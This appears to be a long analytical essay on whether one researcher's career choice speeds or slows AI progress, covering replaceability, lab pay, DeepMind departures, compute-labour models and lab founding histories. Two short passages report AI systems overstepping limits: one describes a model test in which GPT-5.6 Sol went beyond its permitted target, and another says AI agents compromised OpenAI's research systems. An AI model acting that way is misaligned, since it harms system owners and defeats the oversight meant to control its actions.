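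A job offer is evidence that the chosen candidate is better than the runner-up, because the employer has compared them and preferred one. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes this argument, while accepting that hiring rounds select imperfectly. The size of the implied gap depends on the number of applicants and on how well the employer can judge them. If ability follows a bell curve, the best applicant is on average 0.54 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up among ten applicants, and 0.36 ahead among a hundred. Interviews are also unreliable. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real ability, the top scorer's average lead is half as large, or 0.18 standard deviations among a hundred applicants.

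That advantage is small, and an ordinary engineer with an offer from a popular lab should assume theirs is about the same. It could still matter a good deal if small differences in ability lead to large differences in results. For someone who believes the work does harm, being better at it is a reason to stay away, unless being better means being more careful.

### 80,000 Hours and the defence it gave up

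Many people first met the replaceability argument through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill, a philosopher who founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, used it to defend well-paid jobs that many people consider unethical. In his main example, Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and give away much of her salary. MacAskill argues that such jobs are competitive, so someone else would take the post if she declined it. She therefore makes others worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement, which he thinks unlikely. Her replacement would probably not donate as much, because few people do. He does not extend the defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as that of a hit man.

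A figure in the same paper weakens the example. When MacAskill compares charity work with giving, he guesses that half the benefit of a typical charity job would happen anyway. If half the harm of a petrochemical job would also happen anyway, Sophie still causes the other half. Her donations may outweigh that harm, but she can't ignore it.

Todd used almost this reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where he retreated from the argument. He wrote that people know only that their real effect is smaller than it looks, and that half of a large harm is still a large harm. An employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, and organisations often say that their second choice is much worse than their first. Whoever would otherwise have taken the job is also free to do something else, with effects that are hard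 to trace. Todd suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

He also apologised, writing that in its early days 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as “a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs”. He had written in his comment under Kuhn's essay that the organisation never said this. He seemed to regret most that people had also concluded they would make no difference at good organisations, and that some may have stayed away from them, including from 80,000 Hours.

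80,000 Hours now calls the replaceability argument "not that strong" when applied to frontier AI companies. Besides the evidence from job offers, it points out that the labs pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests they are short of talent. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that there is a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

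The point about modelling is the weakest of these. Kuhn had argued something similar, and Christiano replied that not knowing the details of a labour market is no reason to assume that one more applicant means one more worker. He thought the best guess was still the ordinary economic one, that other people partly offset what one person does. This seems right, but it doesn't make replaceability an excuse, because someone who can't tell whether the net loss is 0.2 or 0.8 of a worker can't treat it as zero.

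80,000 Hours last made substantial changes to its page on AI companies in August 2024, and it does not appear to have revised its view of replaceability in 2026. Its advice this year has been mostly about timing and the range of useful jobs. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) about his new book, Todd said that AI might soon automate AI research and that people without a technical background could help to steer what follows. He still uses the idea of a quality gap when he compares careers. On the podcast behind The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he listed “personal fit”, meaning how good someone would be at a job compared with other people. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier labs that they have rare expertise and influence, which may soon disappear. This is more about what they could do with their position than about the work itself, but it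 assumes that they are not interchangeable.

### When scientists die or lose their posts

Nobody can observe both what happens if Ruth accepts the job and what happens if she declines it. Economists have come closest by studying the deaths of researchers, which usually have nothing to do with how well their fields were doing.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and by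 the fifth year this rise had made up for the fall.

Output in the whole subfield rose by 5.2 per cent on average, though the data are compatible with anything from a very slight fall to a rise of about 11 per cent. The estimate excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so it measures how everyone else responded rather than the full change in the subfield.

The people who filled the gap mostly came from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep these people out. Outsiders seem to have simply been reluctant to challenge them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a field will slow down when a leading researcher leaves, because the exit may make room for people with newer ideas. But Azoulay and colleagues warn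 against applying their results to "big science", where the cost of equipment concentrates a field in a few large teams. That warning may apply to frontier AI, where an outsider with a good idea may need a data centre rather than the laboratory and grant she would need in biology.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied ordinary inventors instead of stars. They linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, then followed the co-inventors of both. Eight years after a death, surviving co-inventors earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 per cent lower.

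When an inventor died, their immediate partners lost a good deal, but other inventors at the same employer who had never patented with them suffered no measurable loss. These colleagues were slightly more likely to be employed and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion and their access to the firm's resources.

The loss was greatest where two people had worked together closely, and most of it was inventions they could no longer make together. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners gradually learn how to work with each other, and that a survivor can't quickly rebuild this with someone new. An employer should therefore find it easier to do without someone who declines a job than someone who leaves one. When an engineer resigns after five years, her team loses what it had learned about working with her, whereas a candidate who turns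 down an offer has no such history with the team.

Dismissals give similar results. Fabian Waldinger studied the scientists who stayed in German universities after the Nazi government expelled their Jewish colleagues. Jaravel and colleagues report that he found losing a co-author of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry, with no wider effect across the university. Science as a whole lost less than Germany did, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research abroad.

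These studies show that a missing person's close colleagues lose roughly a tenth to a fifth of their output, and that firms and fields can often make up for this. An engineer who resigns from a frontier lab should therefore expect to set back her immediate team for longer than she sets back the company. None of the studies measures the work the missing person would have done.

### What AI pay says about scarcity

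AI companies have offered enormous sums for a few people. Meta's reported billion-dollar offer to one researcher is the extreme case. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from the startup Character.ai, in a deal that also brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped build Google's early chatbot. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google has also given some DeepMind researchers stock they can keep sooner than usual, to make it harder for rivals to lure them away.

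A company that pays one researcher $50 million more than it would pay the next best presumably thinks the difference between them is worth at least that much. High pay is therefore good evidence of a quality gap at the very top. It is weaker evidence about the net loss fraction, which depends on how many people come forward when pay rises, not on how high pay already is. We can infer almost nothing from a star's offer about the hundreds of engineers the same company hires on its standard terms.

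High pay can have causes other than a shortage of good people. If a researcher at a frontier lab directs a billion dollars' worth of computing and chooses experiments that are 5 per cent more useful than her replacement's, the difference is worth $50 million, even though the replacement is nearly as good. A company may also pay to keep someone's knowledge away from a competitor. MacAskill notes that morally controversial work tends to pay more because fewer people want to do it. If that partly explains high pay in AI, people who decline these jobs are already making employers pay more.

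A shortage of chips also changes the net loss fraction. Suppose few people can do the work, so s is 0.2, but a lab only has enough chips to keep a certain number of researchers busy. It will want about that number whatever they cost, so d might be 0.1. The net loss fraction is then 0.1/0.3, or about a third, compared with 0.83 when d was 1. So most refusals can still lead to a replacement even when talent is very scarce, because the lab will bid as high as it must.

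### The departures from Google DeepMind

In June 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within 48 hours. Shazeer, by then a co-leader of its Gemini models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had already gone to start his own company. Kahn reports that Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent the following Monday, so investors evidently did not think Google could replace these people easily. They may also have taken the exits as a sign of existing trouble.

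Google certainly had trouble afterwards. It had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model still wasn't out on 10 August, when Nolan (2026) reported on the delays in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. By then Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was leaving too, and Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Google was paying some staff large bonuses to stay. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people were burning out.

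The model was probably in trouble before Shazeer and Jumper resigned in mid-June, the month it was due. Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize AI coding, and one of them dated many of the mistakes to the summer of 2025, about a year before the resignations. The employees who spoke to Nolan also listed frustration at falling behind among the reasons for leaving, so the delays may have caused some of the departures. Losing Shazeer can hardly have helped, but nobody has shown how much of the delay it caused. Google had already begun to train Gemini 4, and by December that model was among the strongest available to the public, which suggests that the company could recover without him.

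Researchers also left for other reasons. Some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, which draws on a CNBC report, many researchers were frustrated that they had limited access to Google's AI chips, called TPUs, while Google sold access to competitors such as Anthropic. They reportedly also disliked the bureaucracy.

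If a shortage of chips held DeepMind back, losing a researcher hurts it less than his reputation suggests, because colleagues can use his computing time. Jaravel and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why inventors did slightly better after a death elsewhere in their firm. DeepMind may have been short of both people and chips, which would also fit the reports from the company. But those reports don't support the claim that Google fell behind simply because it ran out of talented staff.

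For AI as a whole, it matters more where these people went. When Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI, he stayed in the field. O'Callahan did not go to a rival, so his resignation may have left the field with one fewer worker. News reports tend to count both kinds of exit as part of the same exodus.

A move to a rival can even speed up the field, if the researcher gets more chips or fewer layers of management there. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that Jumper's main motive was money and thought he would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. If Kahn is right, Jumper's departure from Google may have slightly sped up AI research as a whole.

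## How much one researcher changes the pace of AI

When a researcher leaves AI and nobody replaces her, how much progress slows depends on what resources the field uses besides people, and on whether more of them could make up for her absence.

### What AI research is made from

Labs improve their models partly by training them with more computing power, or compute, and partly by having researchers find methods that reach the same capability with less. Promising ideas often fail when someone trains a model with them, so research needs a great deal of compute for experiments. It also needs data, from web pages to the practice tasks on which labs train their agents. AI agents now do part of the researchers' work, which takes even more compute.

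All of these inputs are growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast, many from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The staff of frontier labs doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, though one estimate puts the cut at nine-tenths.

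Economists describe progress in methods with an equation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of a lab's existing methods, K is its research compute, and L is its research labour. F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort, and θ only sets the scale. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for people duplicating each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues add data separately from this equation, because a shortage of good data could hold models back however good the methods are.

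### Whether compute can replace researchers

Economists disagree most about F. If compute and people are good substitutes, a lab that loses researchers can run more experiments and choose them less carefully. If they are complements, extra chips achieve little without people to design the experiments, and vice versa. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent. Compute and people are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

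Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to pay in that time, and the labs used far more of it per person. On these figures, σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But the best models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

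Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and their data are too rough to settle it. Their staff counts include people in sales and operations. For research compute, they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. A wrong ratio does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant for ten years, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

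Researchers at the labs tend to say that compute limits progress more than research labor does. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five of them. They expected a lack of compute for experiments to hold progress back even if each employee were replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. One reply is that compute per researcher has already risen enormously without either input becoming a hard limit. This reply is weaker if near-frontier experiments matter most, because labs cannot necessarily run many more of those than they used to.

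Who is right about σ hardly matters for a single resignation, though, because σ governs what happens after a large change, such as a 900-fold increase in labour or the loss of half the staff. The effect of losing one person depends on how much the last researcher adds today, which we can partly infer from how labs spend. If an extra dollar of pay produced more research than an extra dollar of compute, a sensible lab would move money from chips to people until the two produced the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues show that the percentage fall in research effort is then the percentage of researchers lost multiplied by labour's share of spending. If pay is a third of the budget, losing 1 per cent of researchers reduces research effort by a third of 1 per cent. The rule misleads when a lab cannot buy the chips it wants, which was reportedly a problem for DeepMind's researchers.

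### An illustrative estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of progress varies with the square root of the number of researchers, and that the field has 5,000 of them. If one researcher leaves and nobody replaces her, progress slows to √(4,999/5,000) of its earlier speed, a loss of 0.01 per cent, or about 53 minutes over a year. If she contributed as much as a hundred average researchers, it slows to √(4,900/5,000) of its earlier speed, a loss of about 1 per cent, or 3.7 days over a year.

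A square root means an exponent of 0.5, but there is little evidence on the true exponent. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would be about five times faster with ten times the compute, which implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute. If doubling every input would double progress, that leaves 0.3 for people and everything else. Epoch AI's estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models is consistent with this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.7 for thinking work, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research and development spending. But that share is for research in general, and AI research uses unusually expensive equipment.

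*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 report on how AI speeds up its own research, offers another clue. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's compute and 40 per cent of its people. If those two losses would reduce output equally, and the exponents on people and compute add up to 1, the exponent on people is about 0.41. But OpenAI didn't design the survey to measure this, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output.

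The table shows how long the field would be set back over a year under different assumptions.

| Exponent on researchers | Researchers in the field | Loss of an average researcher | Loss of someone worth a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| 0.3 | 5,000 | 32 minutes | 2.2 days |
| 0.7 | 5,000 | 74 minutes | 5.1 days |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 4 hours 23 minutes | 18.7 days |
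| 0.5 | 20,000 | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

The size of the field matters more than the exponent, and it depends on who is counted. A few hundred people may decide how a lab trains its largest models, while many thousands publish papers that those people might read.

All these figures assume that nobody replaces the researcher who leaves. With a net loss fraction of 0.2, and newcomers as good as the person who left, the 53-minute delay falls to about 11 minutes. Growth in the field also shortens the delay. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the field still has to do the missed work later, but a field working three times as fast makes up 53 minutes of work in about 18 minutes.

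Even so, an hour could matter a great deal. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Then 53 minutes would lower it by about one in a million, which would save 8,000 of eight billion lives on average. But if advanced AI will prevent ten million deaths a year, the same delay would also lead to about a thousand deaths. Nobody knows the true size of either effect, so a person who expects both has to guess which is larger.

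### Which jobs speed AI most

Many people at an AI lab never train a model, and they affect the pace through different inputs. In its 2024 advice, 80,000 Hours judged that scaling (training larger models on more data with more compute) sped the field up most. It thought better model designs and better data might also matter a lot. It gave a lower rank to post-training, which turns a newly trained model into a useful one, for example by fine-tuning it for a product.

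Post-training has turned out to matter more than its low ranking suggested. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that a project called RLSlow convinced him in mid-2023 that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The method starts with a model that has already learned from text, a stage called pretraining, and trains it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, reasoning models have been at the core of AI's improvement for the last two years. Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model gained there. But someone who avoided pretraining in 2023 to stay out of the main race could easily have ended up in it.

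Reasoning models also show how uneven individual contributions can be. If a team of 20 brought them forward by three months, each member would account for four or five days, a little more than the hypothetical researcher worth a hundred others. We can identify such a team only afterwards, and many others must have spent 2023 on ideas that failed. Ideas also reach other labs through gossip, job moves and public clues, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which suggests that once one lab shows that something is possible, the rest may put a lot of effort into copying it.

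Chip designers add compute, usually after a delay of years. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI's first chip of its own, built to run finished models, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per watt at its peak as the commercial systems in the test. If 1,000 people designed a chip that gave a lab with a tenth of the field's compute half as much again, the field would have 5 per cent more compute. If progress varies with the square root of compute, it would then run about 2.5 per cent faster, a gain of nine days a year. Each designer's share would be 13 minutes for every year the chip is in use, which after four years roughly equals the average researcher's 53 minutes. O'Callahan gave the delay as a reason for staying, but it affects when chip design speeds up AI more than by how much.

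People who build and sell products speed up AI by bringing in money for research. If the pace of progress also rises with the square root of research compute, a salesperson matches the average researcher by increasing the field's research compute by 0.02 per cent. If the field spent $100 billion a year on that compute, she would have to add $20 million. A good salesperson at a large lab might bring in contracts worth that much, but some of the money pays for serving the customers, and some of those customers would otherwise have gone to a rival. Most sales jobs therefore probably affect the field's overall pace much less than research jobs do, though they may matter a lot to which lab leads.

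### Safety research that improves products

Some safety research also speeds up AI development. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want, but it also made the systems much easier to sell. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same method.

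80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF arguably sped up the field and left less time to deal with the dangers. It still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, but notes that people disagree sharply about which research does. Critics of the labs argue that most safety work there gives companies a reason to keep scaling and doesn't address the hardest problems. Defenders reply that a lab's systems will never be aligned unless someone inside the lab works on alignment, and that today's models follow instructions far better than people expected ten years ago.

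Both sides are weighing the time lost against the risk removed. If an extra year is worth one percentage point of risk, as supposed earlier, a technique that brings advanced AI forward by a month has to cut risk by more than a twelfth of a point to justify the lost time. Nobody has measured how much RLHF sped up AI or how much it reduced risk. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, so they would probably have found something similar before long. That makes RLHF's inventors less responsible for both the acceleration and the safety benefit.

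Newer alignment work also serves both safety and sales. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model's better alignment as a reason for customers to give it more tasks. In one test with difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target it had permission to work on 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This improvement serves both purposes because a model that attacks systems it was told to leave alone is dangerous and hard to sell.

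Safety staff can also slow a lab down directly by finding a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title as the November one, says that after AI agents compromised the company's research systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, and in the following week the compute for Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59 per cent. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the restriction mostly changed which models they worked on rather than how much compute they used.

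### What automation does to one person's weight

The estimate so far treats people as the only source of research labour, which was roughly true until 2025. OpenAI estimated in its November report that by October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

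The agents' success varied widely by type of work. They completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures of 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

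The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

These figures could mean that the field depends less on each person. If a day of an agent's work is worth a tenth of a researcher's, then 5,000 researchers with 5.7 agents each do the work of 7,850 researchers. If one of them leaves and her colleagues take over her agents, the field loses one part in 7,850 of its capacity, and the annual delay falls from 53 minutes to about 33.

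The other reading is that each person directs more agents. If her colleagues already run as many as they can supervise, hers stop when she leaves. The field loses 1.57 parts in 7,850, which is again one in 5,000, so the delay is still 53 minutes. Infobae reports that METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, found the company's models improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. At that pace, 53 minutes bring as much progress as 100 minutes did before.

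In late 2026, the second reading best fits people who choose what to work on. Researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who worked on pretraining the later model had developed ideas in conversation with an agent. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The first reading better fits specialists whose job is to help others. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report, gives the agents' success rate at answering technical questions as 72 per cent.

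The position of the first group may not last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes research as many tasks that all have to be done, and better AI shrinks the share that only people can do. While some of those tasks remain, they delay everything else, so whoever does them well has unusual influence until none are left. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still better than the agents at judging ideas but had no confidence that this would continue for long.

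AI has probably not yet reached the point where it can keep speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent. Even if AI makes Anthropic staff four times as productive, as they reported, the increase is only about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the true return is rising.

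### Whether delay now means faster progress later

Some people who fear AI still argue against slowing it down. 80,000 Hours sets out their reasoning, known as the hardware overhang argument. If progress in methods slows while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, researchers will have far more chips to run the missing methods on when they find them. AI may then improve so suddenly that nobody has time to study the systems that come just before the dangerous ones. If chips grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, a method found a year later can run on more than three times as much compute.

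The argument is strongest if research halts for a long time while companies keep building data centres. It is weaker if slower research also discourages them from building, since investors pay for chips partly because they expect better models. Much progress in methods also seems to depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. A lab short of compute therefore could not have found and used all the same methods earlier, when AI was further from dangerous capability.

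The overhang created by one researcher's departure is as small as the delay, since the supply of chips grows by only about 0.012 per cent in 53 minutes. Size is therefore no reason to dismiss one and not the other. The choice depends on whether an extra hour of preparation is worth more than avoiding very slightly faster progress afterwards. The effect on the overhang also depends on the researcher's job. When an algorithms researcher leaves, chips get a little further ahead of methods. A chip designer's departure has the opposite effect, so O'Callahan's resignation, if it slowed anything, slightly reduced the overhang.

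## How careers draw in money, colleagues and rival companies

The estimated delay of an hour for an average researcher, or a few days for an exceptional one, includes only the work that person would have done. Sometimes a career move also creates a new company with its own investors, chips and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both began when people who disliked the direction of AI decided to build it differently. Their founders acted on something close to the build-alternatives argument, but they built more AI labs.

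### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started it. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. “If it's going to happen anyway”, he wrote, it would be good for “someone other than Google to do it first”. According to Tom's Hardware, which quotes the email, DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's founding. Ten years after the email, O'Callahan's colleagues explained why they stayed at Google with the same reasoning Altman had used to set up a competitor.

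Musk was worried too. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he traced the company to a 2015 meeting with Google's co-founder Larry Page (Fortune, 2026). Musk said that Page had called him a “specieist”, meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk had reason to present OpenAI's origins as noble, since he helped to found the company and was now suing it, but his emails from the time fit his testimony. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him “extreme mental stress”.

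OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text the same day, including the hope that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed “as is possible safely”, though the version now on OpenAI's website leaves out “safely”.

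Ilya Sutskever, whom MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) called a wunderkind, left Google to direct research at OpenAI. The backers announced that they had committed $1 billion. Musk had insisted on a figure that large because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to the company's account in Fortune (2024). Drago therefore overstates the funding when he describes a billion-dollar donation.

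OpenAI's launch pushed up pay. On launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. OpenAI had offered its founding staff $175,000 each, and the day after the launch it raised their salaries by $100,000. In February Musk told Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, to raise pay further, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

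The supply and demand elasticities behind the net loss fraction, s and d, also determine how much a new employer enlarges a field. If a company offers J new posts at the going rate, total employment grows by J × s/(s + d). In a field that people can easily enter, with s at 2 and d at 0.5, 100 new posts add 80 workers. With s at 0.2 and d at 1, they add only 17, because other employers cut 83 posts. Deep learning in 2015 was probably closer to the second case, since few people could do it well. But higher pay also attracts students to a subject, so the field would have grown more over the following years.

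OpenAI's openness helped its competitors too. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run over obstacles. That month he also wrote that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year and needed to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Brockman outlined a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit company from 2018, and it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Its founders had wanted an institution that did not need to make money, but they had also wanted to beat Google and came to think that a non-profit could not afford to.

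### Anthropic as an answer to OpenAI

Anthropic's founders worried that OpenAI was becoming too commercial and letting its safeguards slip, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Seven of them left in 2021 to start Anthropic. Contrary Research notes that Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. The founders offered AI systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust".

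A company that wants to make AI safer has some reason to build the most powerful models itself. 80,000 Hours argues that a responsible lab at the cutting edge can study the systems that matter most, set an example for other labs and lobby more effectively for good laws. But the lab must stay at the cutting edge, which takes a great deal of money.

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* also reports $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing.

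Not all of this is new money for AI, since an investor who wanted a stake in a leading lab could have put more into OpenAI instead. Some of it also returns to the investors, because several of them sell computing to Anthropic. But it seems very unlikely that the whole sum would have reached the field if the seven founders had stayed where they were.

In October Anthropic, which was founded to be more careful than OpenAI, filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety, concludes that the core business plan is “closing the loop”, which means using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it tells investors that it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

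### The companies founded since 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in turn and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company had raised $3 billion by January 2026. That month, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver was starting Ineffable Intelligence in London. Some of Silver's colleagues from DeepMind's game-playing projects had already left to found Reflection AI. All three companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human.

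Silver's complaint about the large labs is technical. He thinks language models are limited by what people already know, and he wants systems that learn from their own experience. He is proposing a different method for reaching the same goal, which offers little to someone who objects to the goal.

In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop with three well-known colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean said the company, a public benefit corporation, might make decisions against its purest financial interests, which recalls OpenAI's 2015 promise. Google will invest in it and sell it cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo about the changes that “we have to accelerate all this work”. Google was by then struggling to keep up with OpenAI and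 Anthropic, whose founders had wanted AI to be in safer hands.

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett all worked at Epoch AI, which Fortune describes as a nonprofit industry watchdog, before founding Mechanize in 2025 to automate the economy. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. The skills and contacts people gain while studying AI's dangers can evidently also help them speed up its development.

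### Faster releases and shared safety policies

Drago credits a few choices, including OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT, with bringing general intelligence decades closer. As evidence, he says that experts' timelines have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But forecasters would also have shortened their timelines if they had learned that the problem was easier than they thought.

The order of product releases is better evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had built a chatbot but had not opened it to the general public, and it announced one called Bard ten weeks later. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude, having trained an early version the year before and held it back. Google opened Bard to users the following week. Because all three companies already had the technology, this sequence is stronger evidence that ChatGPT's release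 brought forward products and the investment that followed than that it brought forward the underlying research.

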